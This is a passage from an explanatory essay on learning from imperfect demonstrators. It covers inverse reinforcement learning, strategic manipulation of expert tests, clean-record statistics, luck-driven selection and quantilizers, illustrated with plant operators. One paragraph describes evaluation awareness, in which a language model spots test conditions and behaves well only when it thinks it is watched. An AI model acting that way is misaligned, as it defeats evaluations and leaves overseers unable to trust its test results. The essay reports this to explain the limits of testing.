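A student can also try to work out its demonstrators' goal and then find its own way to achieve it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It could help when demonstrators have sensible goals but pursue them badly.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use each demonstrator to rule out possible goals. Suppose the managers want to know how many needless shutdowns are worth accepting to prevent one accident. If one operator is right to shut down when the chance of an accident is 2%, the number must be at least 50. If another is right to dismiss alarms when the chance is 0.5%, it can be at most 200.

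Imperfect demonstrators give looser limits on what the goal could be. Someone must state how far from ideal each demonstrator's behaviour could be, and the method keeps every goal under which all the demonstrators fall within their stated margins. Adding a demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible goals. Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right goals even if no demonstrator is close to ideal, provided that the demonstrators' behaviour covers enough different situations and the stated margins are informative.

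The managers would have to supply those margins, so they would need to know something about each operator's skill. A generous margin is safe but rules out little, while one that is too small can rule out the truth. If the managers wrongly vouch for an operator who dismisses alarms with a 5% chance of an accident, his behaviour implies that preventing an accident is worth at most 20 shutdowns. That contradicts the first operator's behaviour, so the managers would at least notice a problem. If the first operator were missing from the data, they would not notice it.

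Without such information, a more sophisticated method may not help. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider teachers who share a goal but each misjudge it slightly, and who act perfectly on their own version of it. They prove that even with infinitely many teachers and unlimited data, no learning method does better in the worst case than picking one teacher at random and following that teacher throughout, which they call the uniform mixture.

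Their proof uses a choice between three actions. In the plant, these could be shutting down, slowing the line and carrying on. Suppose safety and output matter equally and slowing the line is best. Operators who overrate safety shut down, and those who overrate output carry on. With the right amount of error, exactly a third of the operators choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then construct a second case in which a different action is best but the operators split into the same equal thirds. Someone who sees only the operators' choices cannot tell the two cases apart.

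This is a worst case. The same paper shows that the uniform mixture comes close to the ideal when the teachers' misjudgements are small. For one-off choices, which don't affect later situations, a learner can also recover the best action whenever the data are enough to identify it. The worst-case proof covers only what a learner can infer from the teachers' behaviour, so the managers could still avoid the worst case by finding out how some of the decisions turned out.

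### Choosing whom to ask

A student that can ask questions may learn more from a less reliable teacher than from a better one. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show why, using a version of the ranking formula from RLHF, with a factor β for the teacher's reliability:

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value))

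A teacher with a higher β makes fewer mistakes. Suppose shutting down is better than waiting, and the student needs to know by how much. An operator with a β of 50 will recommend shutting down almost every time, whether the difference is 0.5 or 5. An operator with a β of 1 will recommend it 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5, and 99% of the time if it is 5. After several similar questions, the student can estimate the difference from how often the second operator makes a mistake.

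*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides when to ask for feedback and which teacher to ask. In one simulation, the system recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, one of whom answered at random. It earned more reward when it chose which professor to consult than when the professor was picked at random. The paper also notes that three well-known studies treated all human feedback as coming from a single teacher, although people in those studies disagreed with one another 23–37% of the time.

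In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying cost and accuracy. The system had to compare vaccines, and it found the most effective one with few tests. A rule that vaccinated people at random and never tested them scored slightly higher on average because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine was best. A plant that judged its training method by short-term costs could likewise favor one that saves money but doesn't reveal what works best.

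Barnett and colleagues assume that the student already knows how reliable each teacher is. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate reliability from the teachers' answers, starting from a pair of options whose order is known, so one known answer is again very useful. Barnett and colleagues' result also applies only to people who make more mistakes when the options are close in value, which excludes the operator who distrusts the pump's sensor and gives the same wrong answer however much is at stake. Even a teacher whose mistakes are informative is a poor person to copy.

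### When safe actions combine into an unsafe one

Even if every demonstrator acts safely, a student that blends their actions may not. Suppose a compressor shakes dangerously at 3,000 revolutions per minute. When a certain alarm sounds, half the operators slow it to 2,000 and half speed it up to 4,000, and both responses are safe. If engineers train the student to output a single speed and penalise it by the square of its error, it will learn to output 3,000. Measured in thousands of revolutions per minute, the average penalty at that speed is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1, compared with (0² + 2²)/2 = 2 at 2,000 or 4,000. No other speed has an average penalty as low as the unsafe one, so more data of the same kind will only push the student's output closer to 3,000.

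Engineers can avoid this by having the student give a probability to each of several speeds and then choose one. For continuous actions, Beliaev and colleagues use a probability distribution that can have several peaks. But voting has a similar problem when an action has several parts. Suppose a reactor will overheat unless somebody stops the feed, increases the cooling or opens a vent. Operator A stops the feed, B increases the cooling and C opens the vent, and each leaves the other two controls alone. Two of the three operators leave any given control alone, so a student that takes the most common setting for each control separately will do nothing, and the reactor will overheat.

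It is safer for the student to treat each operator's complete response as a single action and follow it to the end. The uniform mixture in Noothigattu's proof likewise never switches teachers partway through. A student that does this loses some of the benefit of pooling, because it can no longer correct one operator's slip with another's better move. Engineers could let it combine moves only where they have checked that the combinations are safe, but checking requires someone who understands the reactor.

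## Can a test exclude a candidate who knows how it works?

The methods that pool all 50 operators also work better when the managers already know the answers to a few test questions. So far, the operators have answered these questions honestly. But if the plant pays a bonus to the operator whom the model imitates, some may become strategic candidates, meaning that they work out how the managers score the test and tailor their answers to it.

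Suppose the managers ask an operator for the probability that a pump will fail today. If the operator says 30%, neither outcome proves the forecast wrong. The managers therefore decide to reject an operator only if they gave the actual outcome a probability below 5%. An expert who knows the true probability and announces it will be rejected less than 5% of the time. But an operator who knows nothing about pumps can always pass by announcing 50%.

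Economists and statisticians have studied whether a longer test can exclude a candidate who knows how it works. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing".

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The managers can check an operator's calibration over many days. They take all the days on which the operator announced about a 30% chance of failure and see whether the pump failed on about 30% of them. Someone who announces the true probabilities will eventually pass, while someone who always says 50% will fail unless the pump breaks down on about half the days.

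In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass the calibration test without knowing anything about what is being forecast. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that anyone can use a random device to produce forecasts that will eventually be calibrated, whatever the outcomes are.

One way to do it is to divide the probabilities into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%. Before each forecast, the operator looks at his own record. If the failure rate in some band has matched the band, or he has never used it, he announces that band. Otherwise, the lowest band must have had too many failures, since it cannot have had fewer than none, and the highest must have had too few. Somewhere in between, a band with too many failures lies directly below one with too few. The operator chooses between those two at random:

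chance of announcing the lower band = shortfall in upper band / (surplus in lower band + shortfall in upper band)

Suppose the two bands meet at 40%. The operator has announced the lower band on 20 days, and the pump failed on ten of them, two more than the eight that 40% would imply. He has announced the upper band on 20 other days, and the pump failed on seven, one too few. He should now announce the lower band with a probability of one third. If the pump fails, his announcement either improves the upper band's record or worsens the lower band's. If it runs, the reverse happens. The expected harm and benefit roughly cancel in either case at these odds, when larger errors count for more. The errors therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

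The resulting forecasts may be useless. If a pump fails every second day, an expert would alternate between 0% and 100%, but someone who says 50% every day is also calibrated. The method does not directly apply to Cooke's calibration scores, which use a different kind of question.

### The general result

Calibration might be a bad test, so researchers defined a test very broadly to find out whether a better one exists. A candidate announces a theory P, which gives the probability of a failure on each day after every possible history. The test then accepts some sequences of outcomes as consistent with P and rejects the rest.

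A test passes truthful experts if, for every process P that might generate the data:

probability, according to P, that the test accepts P ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small number such as 0.05. A test is manipulable if a candidate who knows nothing can pick a theory at random in such a way that, for every possible sequence of outcomes:

probability, according to the candidate's random device, that the test accepts the theory ≥ 1 − ε

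Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, recount that Sandroni proved in 2003 that every fixed-length test can be manipulated if it passes truthful experts and uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, removed the restriction on what the tester may look at and proved that, for any test that passes truthful experts and any number of days, an ignorant candidate can very probably avoid rejection for that long. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, showed that even unlimited data do not prevent manipulation if the tester sees only day-by-day forecasts, except in some exotic tests that no one could use in practice.

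*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a strategy that requires very little calculation from the candidate. The tester has a benchmark forecast and passes anyone who gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the test lasts ten days and the benchmark treats each day as a coin toss, giving each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The candidate picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He beats the benchmark unless the excluded sequence occurs, so he passes with a probability of 99.9%. If each day really were like a coin toss, an expert who said so would only tie with the benchmark and fail.

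### Why one strategy works against every sequence

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) presents the proof as a game between nature and the candidate. Nature chooses a process P to generate the data. The candidate chooses ζ, a probability distribution from which to draw the theory it announces. The candidate's payoff, V(P, ζ), is the probability of passing the test.

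Suppose first that nature must choose P and reveal it. The candidate can then announce P and pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε, because the test passes truthful experts. The candidate can still pass if nature picks with equal probability between, say, a pump that fails on 10% of days and one that fails on 30%, because the random choice and the pump's behaviour together form a single process. The candidate could announce that process, starting with a 20% chance of failure on the first day and adjusting it after seeing whether the pump fails each day.

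The minimax theorem says that the candidate does no worse, apart from an arbitrarily small loss, if he must choose first:

max over ζ of min over P of V(P, ζ) = min over P of max over ζ of V(P, ζ) ≥ 1 − ε

So a single ζ works against every P. For each possible sequence of failures, some P produces that sequence with certainty. For example, one P makes the pump fail on days 3 and 8 and on no others. Since ζ works against all of these processes, it works whatever the pump does.

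The proof needs several conditions:

- The test must be likely to pass a truthful expert under every process that the tester allows for.
- The candidate must know the test and be free to randomise.
- The verdict must come after a fixed number of days, so that small changes in P cause only small changes in the chance of passing.
- The set of allowed processes must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and compact, which means roughly that allowed processes cannot come ever closer to one that is not allowed.

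The second condition suggests keeping the test secret. In their 2008 paper on strategic manipulation, Olszewski and Sandroni give a two-day example with four possible sequences. The tester secretly picks one and rejects the candidate if that sequence occurs and the candidate gave it a probability below 5/8. Since no theory can give two sequences that much probability, a tester who can predict how the candidate will randomise can pick a sequence on which the candidate passes at most 25% of the time. A candidate who can predict how the tester will choose can secure almost 37.5%. Secrecy therefore helps, but choosing the test at random does not help if the candidate knows the odds. At a plant, the first few operators to take a test would probably tell the others about it.

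Ignorant candidates may also be unable to work out the winning strategy, since the minimax proof shows that one exists but not how to find it. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. A calibration test is easier to manipulate, because the recipe above needs only a record of past forecasts and simple arithmetic.

### Asking about histories that never happen

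A tester can demand the candidate's whole theory in advance and examine what it would have forecast after events that did not occur. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that there are tests no ignorant candidate can be sure of passing, but that they must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed.

In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that can exclude a candidate who knows how it works. They start with a list of outcome sequences that includes a continuation of every possible opening. Around each listed sequence, they mark a region of sequences that match it for the first several days, using enough days that the candidate's theory gives the marked sequences almost no probability. They repeat this with ever smaller regions, and the test rejects the theory if the actual sequence falls in a marked region every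 time. A true theory passes with probability one because the probability it gives these regions shrinks toward zero. But every possible opening can lead into a marked region, so a candidate who picks theories at random cannot avoid them all.

A test of this kind requires the candidate to provide a complete theory. For 30 days of a pump either failing or not, that means more than a billion forecasts, one for each possible history. The test also needs unlimited data, because a candidate can still delay rejection past any date he chooses. Even then, it guarantees only that some sequences of outcomes would expose him. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant candidate is likely to fail, and they don't confidently recommend using the test.

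### Narrowing what the candidate may say

Ruling out some theories in advance is more practical. Suppose engineers know that the pump's daily chance of failure never changes and is one of 20 widely spaced values. The managers could require each operator to name one value, then wait until the failure rate shows which is right. An ignorant operator can only guess, and however he guesses, there is at least one value he has no more than a 5% chance of naming.

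This works because the operator cannot answer "I'm not sure which value it is". If the managers allowed that answer, the set of theories would include mixtures and the minimax argument would apply again. Sandroni and Shmaya study a large set that includes mixtures, the processes in which the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its failures. Every finite test for that set is manipulable, but they can construct a non-manipulable test that uses unlimited data.

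Pomatto works out which sets of processes allow a finite test that excludes ignorant candidates. Some weighted average of the processes must differ greatly from each of them. The tester can then compare candidates with an imaginary observer who forecasts using that average.

The tester can also exclude far fewer theories. In one example, Olszewski and Sandroni exclude only those that too often put the probability of a failure near 50%. To pass, a candidate must give the actual sequence at least K times the probability that a coin toss would give it. Suppose K is 20. If the pump behaved like a coin toss, no candidate could pass more than 5% of the time, however they randomised. So every strategy must have some sequences on which it passes at most 5% of the time. But an expert who correctly forecasts 10% on some days and 90% on the others would pass a 30-day test about 97% of the time.

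The drawback is that an expert will fail the test if the pump really is unpredictable. The test also needs a sensible benchmark. If a pump hardly ever breaks down, an operator who says "1%" every day will beat the coin by a factor of 30 within five days. The managers should instead compare operators with someone who knows only how often such pumps usually break down.

*Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) describes a calibration test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate and that fails true experts only on a small set of processes. "Small" is a mathematical term here, so those processes may still be common in real plants.

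### Comparing rivals

The managers have an advantage over a tester with only one candidate because they can compare 50. Suppose that on each of 100 days, one operator gives a pump a 40% chance of failing and another gives it 30%. If the pump fails on 30 of those days, the second operator gave the actual results almost nine times the probability the first did.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a test based on this kind of comparison can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The test takes a fixed number of days and needs no forecasts for histories that never happened. The minimax argument doesn't apply to it because the rival's forecasts depend on the true process. A lone candidate can safely announce a mixture of a 10% pump and a 30% pump, but the mixture will look worse if an expert on the same panel correctly says 30% from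 the first day.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a similar extension of the calibration test. It groups the days by what all the forecasters said, so the days when one said 40% and another said 30% form one group. The failure rate in that group cannot match both forecasts. A true expert passes no matter what the others do, and an ignorant rival fails for all but a small set of true processes, in the same mathematical sense of "small".

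The comparison is weaker if the panel contains no true expert, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test will still pick a winner. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters can hardly ever pass together, but it also fails some true experts. Even this version relies on the forecasters not coordinating their random choices, because otherwise they could act as a single forecaster. Operators coordinate unintentionally when they all copy the same supervisor's forecasts.

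### Making the ignorant stay away

The managers could also try to discourage ignorant operators from applying. They might offer $1,000 to anyone who takes the test and charge $5,000 to anyone who fails. If a true expert fails 5% of the time, the expert gains $750 on average and should accept. An ignorant operator who judges the offer by its worst case should refuse if some sequences would almost certainly make him fail. But if he can manipulate the test, he also fails only about 5% of the time and has the same reason to accept.

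Changing the payments does not solve this in general. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues write in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* that any contract that guarantees an informed expert a profit also lets an ignorant one secure a profit, which they say follows from an earlier result by Olszewski and Sandroni. They instead try to attract only experts whose knowledge is valuable to the person paying.

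In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016), each candidate instead receives a small fixed fee plus the difference between his Brier score and a rival's. The Brier score rewards forecasts that are close to what happens, and a forecaster maximises its expected value by announcing the true probabilities. Suppose the fee is $50, each point of difference is worth $1,000, and an ignorant operator thinks the pump's chance of failing is either 20% or 80%. If the rival is an expert, the average payments are as follows.

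| Operator's announcement | If the true chance is 20% | If the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance | $50 | $50 |
| Always 20% | $50 | −$670 |
| Always 50% | −$130 | −$130 |
| Always 80% | −$670 | $50 |

An expert's expected payoff is at least $50, and it is higher against an ignorant rival. An ignorant operator has no announcement that is safe in both columns, and even if he randomises, his worst case is no better than −$130. The contract works even if the managers observe only one day.

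However, it relies on the assumptions that the ignorant operator judges the offer by its worst case and thinks the rival may be an expert. An optimist or a gambler might accept anyway. Barreras and Riascos also acknowledge that two ignorant candidates who submit identical forecasts can both collect the fee.

A less ambitious contract lets ignorant candidates in but removes their reason to mislead. A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes a proposal by Sandroni that rewards a genuine expert for honesty and encourages a charlatan to "do no harm", meaning not to make the buyer's forecasts worse than they would have been without advice. This would protect a plant that wants forecasts, but its managers still would not know whom to imitate.

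### Sincere candidates and questions that are hard to guess

Many poor candidates are sincere, and the theorems do not apply to them. Pomatto and colleagues point out that a tester can always test and reject an honestly reported opinion. The tester picks an event that should almost never happen if the opinion is right, and rejects the opinion if the event happens.

Suppose the operator who distrusts one pump's sensor says that each of its next 50 alarms has a 1% chance of being real. If engineers investigate and find that five were real, the probability of that result under his forecast was less than one in 6,000. A strategic operator would have hedged, but this one says what he believes. The managers can catch him if they have the resources to investigate the alarms.

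Some tests work even when the candidate knows every detail of them. *The Alternative Factors Leading to Replication Crisis* describes hypothetical experts who claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. An observer who doesn't know how to colour the map can still test them. Each expert puts every country's colour in a sealed envelope, and the observer opens the envelopes of two neighbours chosen at random. The expert then shuffles the colours and they repeat the test. If the map has 100 borders, and every colouring an impostor can produce breaks the rule on at least one of them, the impostor has at most a 99% chance of passing each round. The chance of passing 500 rounds is less than 1%.

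An ordinary exam with known answers can be just as hard to pass by strategy alone. If it has 20 questions with four options each and a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses every answer has about one chance in 260,000 of passing. The theorems do not apply because people can fail the exam even if they report their beliefs truthfully. Someone who honestly gives each option a 25% chance of being correct shows no expertise and fails.

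The exam must also be at the right level. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends giving such tests to novices too, because experts and novices score alike on a test that is too easy or too hard. The plant could give its exam to office staff, tell some of them exactly how the managers will score it, and see whether that helps them pass.

### Chatbots and models that recognise a test

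Candidates may be able to look up answers they couldn't guess. Companies that hire annotators, people paid to label or judge training data, can give qualification tests online, but a candidate at home can paste the questions into a chatbot. If the chatbot gets each question right 90% of the time, a candidate who copies its answers will pass the 20-question exam about 99% of the time. Suppose all ten of the plant's experts pass honestly and half of the 40 non-experts use a chatbot. About 30 people will pass, and only a third of them will be experts.

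A supervised exam would prevent this, as would questions whose answers nobody has yet, such as how blocked a valve will be next month. But someone who passes a supervised exam may still use a chatbot at work. The company would then train its student partly on the chatbot's judgement, however much the annotators know.

A candidate that is a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested from signs such as an unusually tidy task or obviously invented names. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves well only when those signs are present, it will get the same test results as a model that always behaves well, and the likelihood ratio of a pass will be 1. Developers can make it harder to pass this way by building tests from real tasks and by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in normal use. But they cannot safely use real emergencies as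 tests, and a model may easily recognise a staged one.

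## Do good outcomes show skill when failures are rare?

The managers could look at what happened after each operator's past decisions instead of setting a test. Suppose an expert wrongly dismisses one alarm in 1,000, and a non-expert one in 200. The non-expert fails five times as often, but the difference is hard to notice because failures are so rare that many operators in both groups have none.

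### The value of a clean record

If the alarms are independent, the chance of a clean record over n alarms is:

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)^n

Over 200 alarms, the chance of a clean record is 82% for an expert and 37% for a non-expert. An expert is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to have a clean record, so seeing one raises the chance that an operator is an expert from 20% to 36%. The table shows the expected number of the plant's operators with clean records after different numbers of alarms.

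| Alarms per operator | Experts with a clean record | Non-experts with a clean record | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 200 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 36% |
| 500 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 93% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 0.002 | 99.9% |

After 1,000 alarms, a clean record is strong evidence of expertise, but only 37% of experts still have one. The managers can keep more experts by allowing one failure. About seven experts and between one and two non-experts would then pass, so experts would still make up 82% of those who qualify.

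The wait is a bigger problem. An operator who handles ten alarms a month that could lead to serious damage needs more than eight years to reach 1,000. Some failures are also discovered late. If half of the failures in the last 200 alarms are still undiscovered, a record with no known failures raises the chance that the operator is an expert to only 27%.

### The rule of three

The calculation above assumes that the managers know both failure rates. Without that knowledge, they can use the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To derive it, they look for the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

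(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 200 clean alarms, the limit is 15 failures per 1,000 alarms (1.5%). That is three times the non-experts' actual rate, so the record doesn't rule out an operator much worse than a non-expert. To show that someone fails at most once in 1,000 alarms, the managers would need 3,000 clean alarms in a row. An expert whose true rate is one failure in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of producing such a record.

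### Surgeons and driverless cars

In June 2013, England's National Health Service published results for individual surgeons. In *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, Walker and colleagues (2013) asked whether surgeons did enough operations for anyone to detect poor performance from such figures. They calculated how many operations were needed for a 60% chance of detecting a surgeon whose patients died at twice the national rate.

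| Operation | National death rate | Operations needed | Typical surgeon's operations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult heart surgery | 2.7% | 192 | 128 |
| Removal of bowel cancer | 5.1% | 95 | 9 |

A typical heart surgeon would do enough operations in 18 months, while a typical bowel surgeon would need more than ten years. Bowel surgery had the higher death rate, but each surgeon did so few operations that the deaths added up slowly. A bowel surgeon with twice the average death rate would have a 22% chance of losing at most one patient in 27 operations over three years.

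Walker and colleagues warn that publishing such figures could lead to "false complacency" if people read a lack of evidence of poor performance as evidence of good performance. They recommend using outcomes that occur more often, and reporting results by hospital when individual surgeons do too few operations. Comparing whole shifts at the plant would likewise give an answer sooner, but it would not show which member of the best shift to imitate.

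Deaths on the road are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

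Larger fleets have since made some comparisons possible. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, including serious ones. They had 96% fewer reported-injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

These results are good evidence about injuries, but the mileage is far too short to settle whether the fleet causes fewer deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of causing none. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, but that is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

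### When the best record is not the best sign

In the cases so far, a better record has always been at least a slightly better sign of skill. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) describes how the very best records can indicate less skill than slightly weaker ones.

They simulated a game of 50 rounds in which each player's success depends on both skill and past success. One way to write such a rule is:

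chance of success = w × (1 if the last round succeeded, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × c

Here c is the player's skill and w is how strongly one result affects the next. When w is 0, every round depends on skill alone, and when w is 1, the first result repeats forever. Players differ in both c and w, and an observer sees only how many rounds each player won.

The website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that players with about 40 successes were the most skilled on average, and that skill fell as successes rose further towards 50. Winning every round is hard even for a very skilled player if each round is a fresh test, but much easier for a player of ordinary skill if the first success makes the next ones almost certain. Denrell explains that extreme performance therefore points to strong rich-get-richer dynamics rather than exceptional skill.

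Suppose the plant reviews each operator once a month for ten months. An expert has an 80% chance of a good month and a non-expert 50%. Half of each group work on ordinary units, where each month's result is independent of the others. The other half work on units where the first month's result determines the other nine, because a unit that starts cleanly keeps running well and one that clogs at the start stays clogged. The managers see the reviews but do not consider which kind of unit each operator works on.

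| Good months | Expected experts | Expected non-experts | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 87% |
| 8 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 63% |

Almost all the non-experts with perfect records owe them to one good month. Nobody on a clog-prone unit can have exactly nine good months, so an operator with nine must have achieved each one separately. The managers would do much better to imitate an operator with nine good months than one with ten.

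This can happen even when one success does not make the next more likely. If luck affects some people's results much more than others', those people will tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. A more skilled operator whose results vary less may never come first.

Forecasts of rare events are misleading for a related reason. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose an expert reads the signs well enough to predict a quarter of all major leaks, while a reckless operator predicts a leak after one odd reading in three, whatever the reading means. After a leak, the reckless operator is more likely to have predicted it. The managers can correct for this by also counting each operator's false alarms.

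Success is still some evidence of skill. In the simulated tournaments of *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019), the contest for the top places was mainly among the most talented, though nearly all the eventual winners also had better-than-average luck in almost every round. The managers would therefore be wrong to pick operators from the middle of the ranking on principle, but they need to find out whether something other than skill could have produced the best results.

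### When further selection makes things worse

A cautious manager might wait many years and then imitate whoever still has a good record. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a model of 50 competing firms to show that this can backfire when luck lasts.

Each firm has a skill of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus its luck. A firm's skill and luck never change. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. If luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck has a "long tail", meaning that enormous strokes of luck are not much rarer than large ones, the share rises at first but then falls back towards 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

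The difference comes from how much skill raises a firm's chance of performing extremely well. To perform above 5, a skilled firm needs luck above 4 and an unskilled firm needs luck above 5. On a standard bell curve, luck above 4 is about 110 times as common as luck above 5, so nearly every firm that performs above 5 is skilled. With the long-tailed distribution in the simulation, luck above 4 is only 1.24 times as common, so 45% of the firms that perform above 5 are unskilled.

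If luck changes independently in every period, the share of skilled firms rises each period instead of declining. Denrell and colleagues prove this for any continuous distribution of luck. Each period is a new test, so surviving many of them is good evidence of skill. But the share can fall even when luck is not completely fixed. In another simulation, luck accumulated from period to period, and the share still eventually fell when enough firms left each period.

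The same can happen with clean records at the plant. Suppose one operator in ten works on a unit where a wrong dismissal never causes damage. One expert and four non-experts will then have clean records for life, while the other operators fail at the rates given earlier.

| Alarms per operator | Share of experts among clean records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 200 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 36% |
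| 5,000 | 21% |

At first, the managers mostly remove careless operators. Later, they mostly remove experts who have had one of their rare failures, until hardly anyone remains except the five whom the equipment protects. The share of experts peaks at 50%, compared with 93% when every operator's mistakes could cause damage.

Someone who cares only about performance may not mind, since the surviving firms' average performance keeps rising in the model. An investor can profit from a lucky firm if its luck lasts. But the plant wants to copy an operator's decisions on other units, which won't have the same protection.

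### Copying lucky gambles

A student can learn to imitate lucky decisions even when the managers select individual decisions instead of people. Return conditioning, for example, would teach the plant's student to dismiss every alarm, because only a dismissal can cost nothing. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this problem remains however much data the student has.

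In their gambling example, a safe action always earns 1. A gamble earns 1 half the time and loses an average of 6 the other half, for an average return of −2.5. A third action never earns exactly 1, so it doesn't matter here. Suppose the demonstrators chose the safe action and the gamble 100 times each. The log then contains 100 returns of 1 from the safe action and about 50 from the gamble.

A student asked for a return of 1 will copy these 150 cases in proportion, so it will gamble a third of the time:

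average return = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The student loses on average, although it could always have earned exactly what the developers asked for. Its training examples for a return of 1 leave out the 50 gambles that lost, so in those examples the gamble always works.

Making the student always take its most likely action would solve this case, because the safe action is more common among the successes. But if the demonstrators had gambled four times as often as they played safe, two thirds of the successes would come from gambles, and the student would gamble every time.

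Paster and colleagues prove that a student trained in this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a demonstrator reached it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out:

P(next situation | history, goal reached) = P(next situation | history)

A goal such as "earn 1" fails this condition, because a gambler who earned 1 must have won the gamble. The goal "take an action that earns 1 on average" satisfies it. The ESPER method therefore sorts the demonstrations into groups so that knowing a demonstration's group gives no information about luck. It then labels each demonstration with its group's average return and trains the student on those labels. In the gambling example, each group could contain everyone who took the same action, whether they won or lost.

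The experiments compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task was 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

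According to Paster and colleagues, the problem had not shown up in most standard tests of such methods because those tests involved little or no chance. If the same moves in a game always have the same result, a successful sequence of moves is worth copying.

ESPER's averaging removes luck only from outcomes in the data, so it cannot account for a disaster that has not happened yet. If dismissing a certain kind of alarm causes an explosion once in 10,000 times and the log contains 500 such dismissals, there is a 95% chance that none of them caused an explosion. The group's average return will then look excellent, and the student will learn to dismiss those alarms.

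### How far selection can multiply hidden harm

Engineers may also rank decisions by a measure that leaves out a harm altogether, such as how little downtime each decision caused. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. People can make a similar mistake when they choose whom to copy. *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015) reports an experiment in which people who copied successful peers made more selfish choices than people who copied common behaviour.

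The paper that MIRI announced, Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers*, proposes a way to limit such harm. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of actions, such as the best 10%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The full range of actions comes from a trusted source, such as human demonstrations, and when q is 100% the quantilizer just imitates that source.

The limit on harm follows from simple counting. When engineers discard part of the data, each remaining demonstration makes up a larger share of what is left, but its share can grow by at most a factor of 1/q:

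share after selection ≤ share before selection / q

If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by each demonstration's harm and adding up gives:

average harm after selection ≤ average harm before selection / q

Suppose the plant has logged 10,000 decisions, and ten of them (0.1%) caused serious damage that the ranking doesn't account for. If the engineers keep the 1,000 top-ranked decisions, those could include all ten harmful ones, so at most 1% of the decisions they keep would have caused serious damage.

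| Fraction kept (q) | Decisions kept | Highest possible share of harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
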